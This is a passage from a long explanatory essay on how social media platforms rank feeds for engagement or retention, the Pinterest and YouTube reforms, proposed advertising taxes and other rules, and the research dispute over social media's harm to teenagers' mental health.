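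The participants had less evidence about surveys. Five of the seven platforms already predicted how users would answer questions about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Several had found that at least one such prediction was associated with long-term retention, but other survey questions showed no such association. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys help retention, but they considered wider use of surveys and better measures of quality the most promising next steps.

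### Pinterest as a test case

Pinterest is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and funded by advertising, so it ought to be under the same pressures as Meta. People use it to collect pictures on themed boards, for example when decorating a room or planning a wedding. In *Pinterest CEO*, Ready (2026) contrasts Pinterest's use of AI with "engagement by enragement".

Pinterest changed its ranking to favour deliberate choices. Its *A better internet is possible* describes measures called "inspired actions", such as saving a picture to a board, which count alongside views. Pinterest also uses in-app surveys and quality labels that people assign by hand, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. Saving a picture is still engagement, though, so part of the reform replaces passive engagement with a more deliberate kind,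 which the workshop participants would expect to be good for retention anyway.

In 2023 Pinterest made the accounts of users under 16 private by default, so that strangers could not find them, and restricted some social features. Using a default matters because few people change their settings. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the option on themselves, while 35% kept them hidden when Meta turned it on for them. Pinterest has also shown teenagers a message during school hours encouraging them to come back after class, but they can dismiss it and carry on.

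Ready credits the 2023 change with winning over Gen Z (born from about 1997 to 2012), after critics had predicted that it would drive them away. Gen Z made up over 40% of users in June 2025 (Marioni) and 57% by the third quarter of 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3*). But most of Gen Z was already 16 or older in 2023 and never had the new default, so the change may have helped Pinterest's reputation but can't have changed the app for most of them.

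Pinterest as a whole has kept growing, according to figures in Media in Canada's *Pinterest reports Q3 revenue growth, record users* (2025) and FinancialContent's *Pinterest (NYSE:PINS) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations, stock drops 14.2%* (2026).

| Third quarter | Monthly users | Revenue | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 537 million | $898 million | about $1.70 |
| 2025 | 600 million | $1,049 million | $1.78 |
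| 2026 | 661 million | $1,170 million | $1.80 |

These figures rule out the simplest version of the critics' claim, that a listed company will lose its audience if it ranks content for something other than viewing time, but they don't show that reform pays better than the alternative. Users outside the United States, Canada and Europe bring in much less revenue each, and they account for 17 million of the 21 million users Pinterest gained between the second and third quarters of 2026. Pinterest is also struggling to charge more for its ads. In the second quarter of 2026 its ad impressions grew by 16% and its ad prices by 1%, according to PYMNTS's *Pinterest’s AI Push Pays Off in Record Users and Revenue*, while Meta's prices rose by 12%. PYMNTS's *Pinterest’s AI Bet on Visual Search Begins Paying Off in Revenue* reports that Pinterest sends advertisers five times as many clicks as it did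 three years earlier. Over a similar period its revenue grew by only about 60%, or 16.6% a year.

Most of the evidence that Pinterest is good for its users comes from the company itself. In 2023 it worked with the Greater Good Science Center at the University of California, Berkeley, on a study of American college students. Pinterest reports that ten minutes on the service protected them against rising burnout, stress and feelings of disconnection. Elsewhere the company says the benefit comes from inspiring content found anywhere. If so, the study is evidence that looking at inspiring pictures helps people, and a rival could offer the same pictures in a feed that people find hard to leave. Pinterest also reports that it leads the industry on a wellbeing score it designed itself, which covers safety, belonging, self-worth and purpose.

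A 2026 Pinterest report on teenagers quotes users who say they feel less pressure to post, and compare themselves with others less, than on other apps. PPC Land's *Pinterest teens re-pin 64% more, avoid posting selfies, data shows* notes that the report doesn't address whether teenagers' searches feed the system Pinterest sells to advertisers. Investors and auditors check Pinterest's revenue, but the most useful check on its wellbeing claims would be an experiment in which outside researchers randomly assigned users to the old or new ranking and compared how they felt some months later.

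### Would the same changes work elsewhere?

Pinterest probably had less to lose from reform than a service built on social contact. In Pinterest's *Q3 2025 Transcript* (2025), Ready described it to investors as a shopping assistant. Social Media Today reports that more than 77% of its active teenage users type searches into it. Somebody who searches for a desk has told advertisers what they want to buy, and an ad for a desk may even be what they came for. Pinterest may therefore be able to earn more from each impression without keeping people on the service for longer.

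People use social networks for different reasons than they use a service for planning a bedroom or saving recipes. Hiding a 15-year-old from strangers matters little when they are planning a bedroom, but it takes away part of a social network's appeal if they hope to win an audience there. Saves are a good measure of a recipe's value but a poor one for a friend's joke. No change to the ranking would stop classmates from comparing their follower counts.

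However, Pinterest and Meta's apps differ less than they used to, because Americans now spend only a small part of their time on Facebook and Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spend much of the rest watching videos from strangers, for which YouTube is a closer comparison than Pinterest.

YouTube has moved away from simple engagement in two steps. In 2012 it began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks, and it reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. It later added satisfaction surveys, which a spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) began in 2016. According to Arab News, the aim was to keep people from feeling bad after hours of uninspired videos.

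Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, explained in a 2021 blog post quoted in OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals* that the company counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars in a survey. If someone watches three 20-minute videos and rates them five, four and two, 40 of the 60 minutes are valued. Few viewers answer surveys, so a model predicts the ratings the others would have given.

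Search Engine Journal reports that clicks and watch time still count as well. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet issues, thinks YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing. Both accounts can be true, because a ranking formula can include a satisfaction term but give it very little weight. To judge the reform, outsiders would need to know that weight and how often it changes what people see.

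### A compulsive user also comes back

The main objection to the reformers is that retention is itself a form of engagement, and people who can't stop opening an app are retained too. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and considered selves, a company that wanted both long visits and retention would show the user almost 15 posts a visit, just short of the point at which the user quits. The user would get almost no benefit from visits of that length, but the company would have no reason to cut them to the ten posts the user actually wanted.

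Reformers can reply that users leave at different points. Some have better things to do and will quit while others still find the feed worthwhile, so a company loses a few people each time it makes the feed worse. The Facebook and YouTube experiments suggest that these losses can be large enough to matter. But the risk of losing users gives the least protection to people with few alternatives, such as a lonely teenager whose only friends are on the app, because they will stay through almost anything.

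Research at Meta gives the critics some support. For *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a video feed in 18 countries, asking each person one of three questions about a video that had just appeared. They then predicted who would return the next day, and were right 78% of the time using only what the company already knew about its users, such as their recent engagement.

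| Survey answer added to the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| Does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| Are you likely to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Knowing whether somebody thought a video was worth their time did not help Meta predict whether they would return the next day. If regret does drive people away, it must take longer than a day. It may well happen gradually, since people rarely abandon a service over one bad video. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish what is good for users in the longer run.

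They then used the question about returning for more posts to adjust the ranking for 14 days. Visits per user rose by about 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.4%, and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. So the question helped to remove posts that people disliked. But a compulsive user could truthfully answer that they were very likely to return. A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict retention will tend to keep this one and drop the question about whether the time was well spent. Facebook Reels already ranks partly by answers to the question about interests, as Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes.

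### Telling the two kinds of user apart

A company can't tell satisfied users from compulsive ones by how long their visits last, or by retention if both come back every day, so it needs other evidence.

Surveys are the cheapest source, but their wording and timing matter. Workshop participants found that people nearly always give a four or a five on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Asking users at the start of a visit about the whole of their previous one gives them time to reconsider, but it misses everyone who has left the platform.

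A company could also compare what people do with what they planned to do. It might ask users on Sunday how long they want to spend on the app that week, then check the total the following Sunday. Allcott and colleagues used the same kind of comparison in their experiment. Someone who regularly exceeds their plan by half an hour a day is probably not satisfied, even if they liked every post.

Surveys of general wellbeing come closest to measuring what critics care about, but they need very large samples. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) within one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, a company would need about 6,300 people in each group, and for an effect of 0.01 it would need about 157,000. Meta could run surveys of either size.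 In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a change intended to encourage "meaningful" social interaction and found no difference in wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. But harm to a minority may not show up in an average, so the company would also have to look separately at groups such as young teenagers or people with eating disorders.

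Interruptions might be the most direct test. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a pause that gave the considered self time to decide would shorten the compulsive 15-post visit towards ten posts, but would not shorten an equally long satisfying visit. Real pauses annoy everyone somewhat, so a company would have to try them on random groups and compare how much visits shorten across feeds and kinds of user. Pinterest's school-hours message already interrupts teenagers in this way, and the share who close the app when it appears would be worth publishing.

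A company that found many compulsive visits this way would still have to decide whether to give up the ad impressions they bring, even though some of the users making those visits would have stayed for years anyway.

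## The case that only rules binding every platform can work

Supporters of binding rules would take that decision away from the company. They argue that a platform that gives up compulsive visits on its own will lose users' time to its rivals, as in the two-platform game. Users can't punish a platform by leaving, because they would lose touch with the friends who stay. A rule that applied to every platform at once would spare companies and users from having to go first.

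A study of American teenagers' phone records suggests that a rule for one company can achieve little. Under a settlement in August 2026, Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. Researchers applied this limit to past records of app use. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reports that it would have affected 7.7% of the teenagers, compared with 63.1% if it had covered five large platforms. Part of the gap is probably because all five platforms would share one two-hour allowance. The settlement also blocks use between midnight and 6 am, which allows a fairer comparison. On the nights it affected, this block would have removed 10 minutes of use if it covered only Meta's apps, and 37 minutes if it covered all five platforms.

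### What students would pay to leave together

The best evidence that users are stuck comes from an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) examined how much TikTok and Instagram are worth to students whose classmates use them, and whether those students are glad the platforms exist.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in an earlier version of the paper. Students chose repeatedly between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for money. The sum changed after each answer until the researchers knew each student's price to within $20. A computer set the real offer, and a student chosen for the study would receive it only if it was higher than the price they had asked for. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate, since asking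 for too much could only lose them a deal they wanted. They went through this for three situations:

1. The student leaves and everybody else stays.
2. The researchers also offer to pay every other participating student at the university to leave.
3. One randomly chosen student decides whether all participating students leave, including the one deciding. Here students could name a payment they would need or a sum they would give up to make it happen.

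The researchers said they would carry out one of the group versions only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at the university. In the Instagram experiment, students estimated the chance of reaching that share at 45% on average. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
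| Payment users need if classmates are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Sum users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |
| All respondents who would prefer a world without it | 57% | 58% |

The fall from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect. The third row is surprising because the average user would have to be paid to quit alone but would pay for everyone to quit. This is a collective trap, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that nobody used it. Among users who wanted the platform gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

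Students might simply have liked the idea of a break from technology, or wanted their classmates to get the payments. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, again offering payments. Students put a large positive value on everyone keeping their map apps, and only 5% wanted a world without the apps.

A better reason for caution is that only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part. Many of the others were worried about privacy, but some didn't want to be without their account while their friends still had one, and these may be the people who value it most. The answers are also hard to reconcile. About 60% of TikTok users preferred that the whole campus leave for four weeks, but only 33% wanted a world without TikTok. A month off with everyone else may be more attractive than losing the app for good. But on Instagram, 46% preferred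 the four-week break and 57% wanted a world without the app. These figures suggest that between a third and three-fifths of student users are trapped, and the share may be lower among older adults, who don't live on a campus.

### Why ordinary measures of benefit fail

Economists often measure what a product is worth to people by how much they would have to be paid to give it up. This works for bread, because someone without bread is no worse off when the neighbours have some, but it fails for TikTok if people who give it up suffer from being left out while others keep using it.

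The sums from the experiment show how. Set the student's wellbeing at zero when nobody uses TikTok. When everybody uses it, the average user is at −$24. Such a user needs $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without TikTok must be $55 worse still, at −$79. The ordinary measure compares the two situations in which everyone else is on TikTok:

measured benefit = −$24 − (−$79) = $55

The measured benefit is $55, even though the product leaves the average user $24 worse off. These sums are rough, since some students would have stayed on TikTok even in the group version, but the error doesn't depend on the exact amounts. If life without an account became $10 worse and nothing else changed, the measured benefit would rise to $65. A company can therefore increase demand by making it more unpleasant to stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues suspect that some features have this effect. They point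 out that TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads from them.

Goodman and colleagues' estimate of what Facebook is worth to its users has the same weakness, because they paid individuals to use it less while their friends carried on as before. So do experiments that pay people to quit and then ask how they feel. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that somebody who quits for a study may still have friends who rarely meet offline because they are all on social media. Such experiments show the effects of one person quitting alone, which could be quite different from the effects of a rule for everyone.

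### Which part of the incentive each rule touches

Even if everyone would gain from acting together, they still need to choose a rule. The main proposals would change different parts of a platform's incentives.

| Rule | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on advertising revenue | How much the company keeps of each advertising dollar | The link between minutes and revenue |
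| Liability for design | The expected cost of a harmful feature | Profit from harms that nobody can prove in court |
| Mandatory defaults | What happens to users who change nothing | The company's reasons to get users to switch back |
| Right to move contacts | The cost of leaving | What the company earns from those who stay |
| Right to choose the ranking | Which posts a user sees | Profit from users who never choose |

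Liability lets people sue over a feature that injures them. In the earlier example, harmful posts earned the company an extra $1.56 per user per month, or about $19 a year. If the posts seriously injured one user in 10,000 each year, and every victim won in court, average damages of about $187,000 would cancel the gain. If only one victim in ten won, the damages would have to be ten times as high. So liability works best against severe injuries with a cause that a court can trace. It works less well against small harms, because few people will sue over ten minutes of lost sleep, even if a hundred million people lose it.

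Changing a default setting is a suitable response to a collective trap because it changes the app for a whole group of friends on the same day. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest regulating the number and types of notifications an app sends by default. Users could turn the rest back on, and many probably would, as most users turned like counts back on when Meta hid them by default.

Moving a contact list to a new service is of little use if the contacts themselves stay behind. A stronger measure, interoperability, lets people on different services follow and message one another, as they can by email. Somebody could then leave Instagram and still see their friends' posts. US senators introduced the ACCESS Act, which would require this, in May 2025, after earlier versions had failed. But if the competing services are also funded by advertising, users will be choosing among companies that all profit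 from the time they spend online.

A right to choose how their feed is ranked would help people who, on reflection, want a different feed from the one they respond to on impulse. Mastodon, a non-profit social network, already lets users adjust their recommendations, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The weakness, again, is that few people change their settings.

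### Would an advertising tax change the feed?

Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, propose a 50% US tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They want to tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can shift profits to low-tax countries. They aim to push companies towards subscriptions.

The table applies a flat tax to the earlier invented example. For simplicity, it leaves out the exemption for the first $500 million and assumes that every user would pay the subscription.

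| Company's monthly income per user | No tax | 30% tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, without harmful posts | $7.80 | $5.46 | $3.90 |
| Advertising, with harmful posts | $9.36 | $6.55 | $4.68 |
| Subscription, without harmful posts | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |

A flat tax on advertising takes the same share of income from the harmful feed and the harmless one. The harmful feed therefore earns more at every tax rate, and a company that stays with advertising has no reason to change its feed. Once the tax passes 36%, the subscription service earns more than either, but a low tax would raise money without changing the feed. For example, US state sales taxes are all below 10%, so extending them to advertising would not make the subscription service the most profitable option, though ITEP, an American tax policy institute, calculates that it could raise $16 billion to $27 billion a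 year.

There is an exception if the harmful feed also costs more to run. Suppose it needs extra moderators at $1.20 per user. Before tax, the harmful posts still leave the company 36 cents per user better off. A revenue tax above 23% would make them unprofitable, because the company pays the moderators in full but keeps only part of the extra revenue. A profit tax would reduce the gain but never turn it into a loss.

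Bloch and Demange, in *Taxation and Privacy Protection on Internet Platforms*, reach the same conclusion about profit taxes in a model of how much personal data a platform exploits. They also find that a tax per user leads the platform to exploit more data, because it then loses less when it drives a user away. The same logic applies to harmful posts. Without a tax, the company in the example profits from them as long as fewer than one user in six leaves. With a tax of $3 a month per user, it would still profit if almost one in four left.

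Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, prove that a high enough flat tax on advertising revenue can make people better off by encouraging subscriptions. In their model, some users trust ads too much, so the platform shows them many ads, and the advertiser raises its price for everyone. Competition doesn't solve this, because two rival platforms bid subscription fees down to zero, leaving advertising as their only source of profit. A tax that starts above a certain ad load works better than a flat one, if subsidies also correct for monopoly pricing. However, because the model holds constant the time people spend on the platform, it supports a case against misleading ads but can't show whether a tax would make the feed less absorbing.

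The economist Paul Romer proposed a progressive tax in 2021. A company would pay nothing on its first $5 billion of US digital advertising revenue and more than 70% on anything above $60 billion. When a company decides what to show in its feed, the tax rate on additional revenue matters most. If showing harmful posts raised its revenue from $60 billion to $72 billion, it would keep at most $3.6 billion of the increase, compared with $6 billion under a flat 50% tax. The company would still have an incentive to show those posts, but smaller costs from lawsuits, moderation and departing users would be enough to outweigh the gain.

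Romer mainly wants large companies to switch to subscriptions or break themselves up. Under his proposed tax, a company with $60 billion of revenue would owe about $22 billion, while two companies with $30 billion each would owe $10 billion in total. But each smaller company would pay a lower rate on its next dollar of revenue, so it would keep more of what it earned by keeping people on its platform longer. Acemoglu and Johnson think breaking up Meta would achieve little, since the separate companies would still depend on advertising.

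A tax could also rise with the time each person spends. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, discuss a proposal by Carnovale and Ramirez under which a platform pays nothing for users below a daily threshold and an increasing amount for those above it:

tax = sum, over users above the threshold, of f(minutes − threshold)

Suppose the threshold is 50 minutes and the platform pays 0.6 cents for each minute beyond it. The harmful feed in the example holds people for 60 minutes and earns an extra 5.2 cents a day, but now costs 6 cents in tax. The harmless feed becomes more profitable, even though the company still sells advertising. The tax acts on the incentive critics object to, but it applies equally to satisfied and compulsive users. The company would still gain by pushing someone from 40 minutes to 50, and no platform would owe tax on a teenager who spent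 49 minutes on each of five apps.

These taxes wouldn't necessarily free people from a collective trap. Acemoglu and Johnson cite the student experiment to support their proposal, but the trap arises from other people's use and doesn't depend on advertising. If everyone else paid $6 a month for Instagram, a student who didn't would still be left out.

### Objections and replies

People may be able to act together without a law. Some of the researchers behind the student experiment have founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers and other firms to encourage groups to take breaks from social media together. They have a stake in its success and acknowledge that nobody knows whether such schemes will spread. A pledge among friends is also easy to break.

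Another objection is that rules protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because Meta can afford lawyers and engineers that a new rival can't. Most proposals therefore exempt small firms. Romer's tax would have applied only to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Belgroun and colleagues discuss limiting the rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Acemoglu and Johnson chose a much lower threshold because they think small platforms can do the same damage. Any exemption weakens the case for binding every platform, since users can move to an exempt app.

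Rules about what a feed may show can also conflict with free speech. The legal scholar John Newman, whom Belgroun and colleagues cite, warns that a legal right to one's own attention would clash with advertisers' right to speak, and suggests a tax as one alternative. Romer sees no constitutional obstacle to an advertising tax and compares it to the American tax on tanning salons. But tanning salons don't publish anything, and Acemoglu and Johnson want their tax to cover news outlets such as the *New York Times*, so courts might disagree with Romer. Rules that set defaults for scrolling and notifications conflict less with free speech, because they apply whatever the posts say.

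A heavy tax may hurt people who can't afford subscriptions the most. *You Will* (2021), a model of the American economy, finds that digital advertising makes consumers significantly better off and that richer consumers pay a disproportionate share of its cost. In the model, even the best mix of taxes and subsidies adds much less benefit than digital advertising did. However, under Acemoglu and Johnson's tax, a company could still offer a limited free service without ads alongside a paid one. The model also assumes that the market supplies too little free media, while the student experiment suggests the opposite for TikTok and Instagram. Still, a tax on all digital advertising would fall on useful free services as well as the traps.

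Finally, regulators may not know what to require. Platforms change their ranking weights often and know far more about the effects than any outsider does. This is a serious problem for rules that specify a design, and Bursztyn and colleagues admit that regulating algorithms would be difficult. Taxes and liability leave the design to the company, which has the data, but somebody must still set the rate or the damages. Belgroun and colleagues reply that governments tax carbon without knowing exactly what a tonne of it costs society, and that they could start with rough measures of harm, such as time spent. But a tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, while an hour on YouTube might be spent on a good lecture or on videos the viewer regrets.

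## The case that the harm is overstated, and the evidence on harm

Taxing harm or awarding damages for it requires some estimate of how much harm there is. Several researchers who study young people think campaigners have claimed far more than the evidence supports. Most of the dispute is about teenagers' mental health, which worsened in the United States and several other Western countries during the 2010s, soon after smartphones and social media spread.

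### The sceptics' argument

In the bestseller *The Anxious Generation*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media rewired childhood and caused an epidemic of mental illness. Odgers (2024) replied in *The great rewiring*, a review of the book, that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects that large and found associations that were small, mixed or absent. Most of the data are correlations. Odgers wrote that when researchers followed young people over time, those who already had mental health problems tended to use social media more, or differently. Distress may therefore lead to use, rather than the other way round. Odgers still thinks the platforms need considerable reform.

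The sceptics' best-known figure comes from the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who in 2019 analysed surveys of more than 350,000 American and British adolescents. Digital technology use accounted for 0.4% of the variation in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*. That is a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so knowing how much time a teenager spends online would barely improve a guess about how they feel.

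Moderate use may also be harmless. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* cites a finding by Przybylski and colleagues that psychological functioning improves as screen use rises, then declines. Particle.news' *World Happiness Report 2026 Finds Sharp Youth Decline* describes a similar pattern, in which people who use social media for less than an hour a day have higher well-being than those who don't use it at all. But teenagers without an account are unusual today and may have few friends or very strict parents, so the comparison can't show that light use improves well-being.

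Haidt's argument also has difficulty explaining trends in other countries. *Happiness and social media* (2026), which reproduces part of the 2026 World Happiness Report, notes that in much of the world young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. Other influences also look stronger. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), across the 47 countries in one international survey, a strong rather than weak sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction six times as large as the gain associated with light rather than heavy social media use.

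In a 2026 talk, Odgers pointed to the adults around teenagers. Overdose deaths among American parents more than doubled between 2011 and 2021, and a caregiver's mental health is among the best predictors of how a child will do. Odgers has tracked thousands of children aged 10 to 14 since 2008, using their phones, school records and sleep data, and says social media use did not meaningfully predict their later mental health. Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* criticises the talk for leaving out direct harms, such as strangers harming children on the platforms.

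### Haidt and Rausch's reply

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, separate two questions that they think their critics confuse: whether social media is safe for adolescents today, and whether its spread caused the rise in mental illness during the 2010s. They consider the evidence on safety overwhelming, and the historical claim highly plausible but harder to prove. They describe themselves as prosecutors and ask readers to decide what is more likely than not, as a jury does in a civil trial. They chose this standard because they think making children wait until 16 for an account would do little harm if it turned out to be unnecessary. Odgers disagrees, and expects bans to push children into less regulated parts of the internet.

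Haidt and Rausch's main complaint about the small correlations is that researchers combine things that should be kept separate. Hancock and colleagues' review of 226 studies found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and a broad measure of well-being, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Haidt and Rausch also look at heavy users separately. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys used it that heavily.

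Both sides can be describing the same data. Suppose a quarter of teenagers are heavy users, and 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Heavy users are then twice as likely to be depressed. Yet the correlation between heavy use and depression is 0.13, the figure in Hancock's review, and heavy use accounts for only 1.7% of the variation in who is depressed. A small share of variation is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a risk, though a doubled risk doesn't show that social media caused the depression.

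Haidt and Rausch answer the point about reverse causation with studies that follow the same children for years. They say that three studies Odgers cited do not support the claim that only distress predicts later use. Two cohorts reported in 2026 lean their way:

- In Melbourne, researchers surveyed 1,195 adolescents every year. Those who used social media for more than two hours a day were more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than one hour, by about 6 in every 100. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13, according to *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*.
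- In London, *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* followed 2,350 pupils from age 11 or 12 until they were 13 to 15. More than three hours a day at the start, compared with half an hour or less, raised the odds of more severe depressive symptoms by 47%. If 20% of the light users reached a given level of symptoms, about 27% of the heavy users would.

Other studies have found no link. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* cites an eight-year study in which the time adolescents spent on social media did not predict changes in their own depression. Where surveys do find a link, it may have another cause. A child who is bullied at school, for example, may use social media more and later become depressed, and no survey can adjust for every such factor.

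An experiment with adults provides good evidence of this weakness. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) used random assignment to measure the effect of leaving each platform, then applied the usual survey methods to the same people. Comparisons between users and comparisons of the same user at different times both gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. This counts against both the 0.4% and the doubled risk as measures of what social media does to people.

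### What happens when people leave

In a deactivation experiment, researchers avoid the problem by choosing at random which users they pay to give up a platform. They then compare those users with users who stay.

Allcott and three other economists published the first large experiment on the effects of leaving Facebook in 2020. They recruited people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, and their main sample was those who would accept $102 to leave for four weeks before the American midterm elections of 2018. Ads for the study reached 1.9 million users, of whom 2,897 entered the random draw. Leaving improved people's well-being, and those who felt worse at the start benefited more.

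The experiment published in 2025 was about 20 times as large and took place before the 2020 presidential election. Meta recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users through their feeds. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks and paid the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Because everyone took a break, the comparison measures only the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

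Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The improvement is equivalent to about 4 in every 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result is less certain because it no longer met the researchers' significance threshold after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

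Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, while the effect of leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results are tentative and need further study. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. It excluded people who were unwilling to leave for $25 a week, who may be those who get the most from the platform or the most compulsive users. Meta employees took part in the research, but the academics, whom Meta didn't pay, had the final say over the analysis and the text.

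Participants used other phone apps for about three-quarters of the time they stopped spending on Facebook and all of the time they stopped spending on Instagram. The experiment therefore compares Facebook and Instagram with whatever replaced them. If Instagram and TikTok were equally harmful, switching from one to the other would show no effect.

### Putting the trials together

In many smaller trials, participants cut down on social media generally. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled 32 of these trials with 5,544 participants and found an average improvement in well-being of 0.17 standard deviations. They call this weak support for restricting use. Haidt and Rausch cite the same review, including its figures for depression (0.19) and anxiety (0.28), as evidence of consistent benefits. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to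 describe a small effect.

A preprint from June 2026, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, pooled 35 trials with 7,160 participants. Restricting use reduced depressive symptoms by 0.22 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19, although results varied a lot between trials. Longer restrictions reduced depression more, whereas Burnell and colleagues had found no consistent effect of length. Length also matters in a dispute over a third review, in which the psychologist Christopher Ferguson found an average benefit of 0.088 that was not clearly different from zero. According to Haidt and Rausch, a reanalysis of Ferguson's trials found that people felt worse during breaks of less than a week, as though in withdrawal, and better after longer ones.

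The small trials find larger benefits than the big deactivation experiment. Small studies give erratic results, and striking results are easier to publish, so the pooled figures may be too high. The difference may also be real, because many of the small trials restricted all social media, while participants who gave up only Facebook could switch to Instagram. Both explanations are plausible. The true effect of a few weeks with much less social media is probably between 0.05 and 0.2 standard deviations for the sort of adult who joins a study.

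Opponents of bans for teenagers count the trials differently. *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth* (2026) reviewed 40 experiments, and one co-author said that restrictions had no effect or caused harm in 40% of them. Some co-authors declare ties to social media companies, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*. This way of counting is misleading when trials are small. The trials pooled by Burnell and colleagues had about 170 participants each, and a trial would need more than 1,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, so many would find nothing even if the effect were real. It is harder to answer the review's finding, reported by ScienceBlog, that none of the 40 experiments included anyone under 16.

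### Project Mercury

Meta began Project Mercury in 2019 to study how its apps affected polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social life, according to a court brief quoted in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). In 2020 it worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test the effects of giving up Facebook for a week. People who did so reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to internal documents.

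The results came out in November 2025 through a lawsuit by American school districts. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the districts' claim that Meta called off further work and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the findings. Haidt and Rausch quote one employee who defended the result and another who compared keeping quiet about it to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

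Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped Project Mercury because its method was flawed. According to Firstpost, he said the study only reflected the opinions of people who already thought Facebook was bad for them, and that the school districts were relying on cherry-picked quotes. His objection to the method has some force, because participants know they have left Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. But every deactivation experiment has this problem. The one Meta helped to run before the 2020 election reduced it by having the comparison group leave for a week too, and it also found an improvement. Project Mercury matters more as evidence of what Meta knew; it adds little to the science, because the published experiments are longer and outsiders can check how they worked.

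### What happened when Facebook arrived

Experiments remove one person from a platform that everybody else still uses. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) instead studied cases where Facebook reached a whole community at once. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at other American colleges, a few at a time. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get it had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates.

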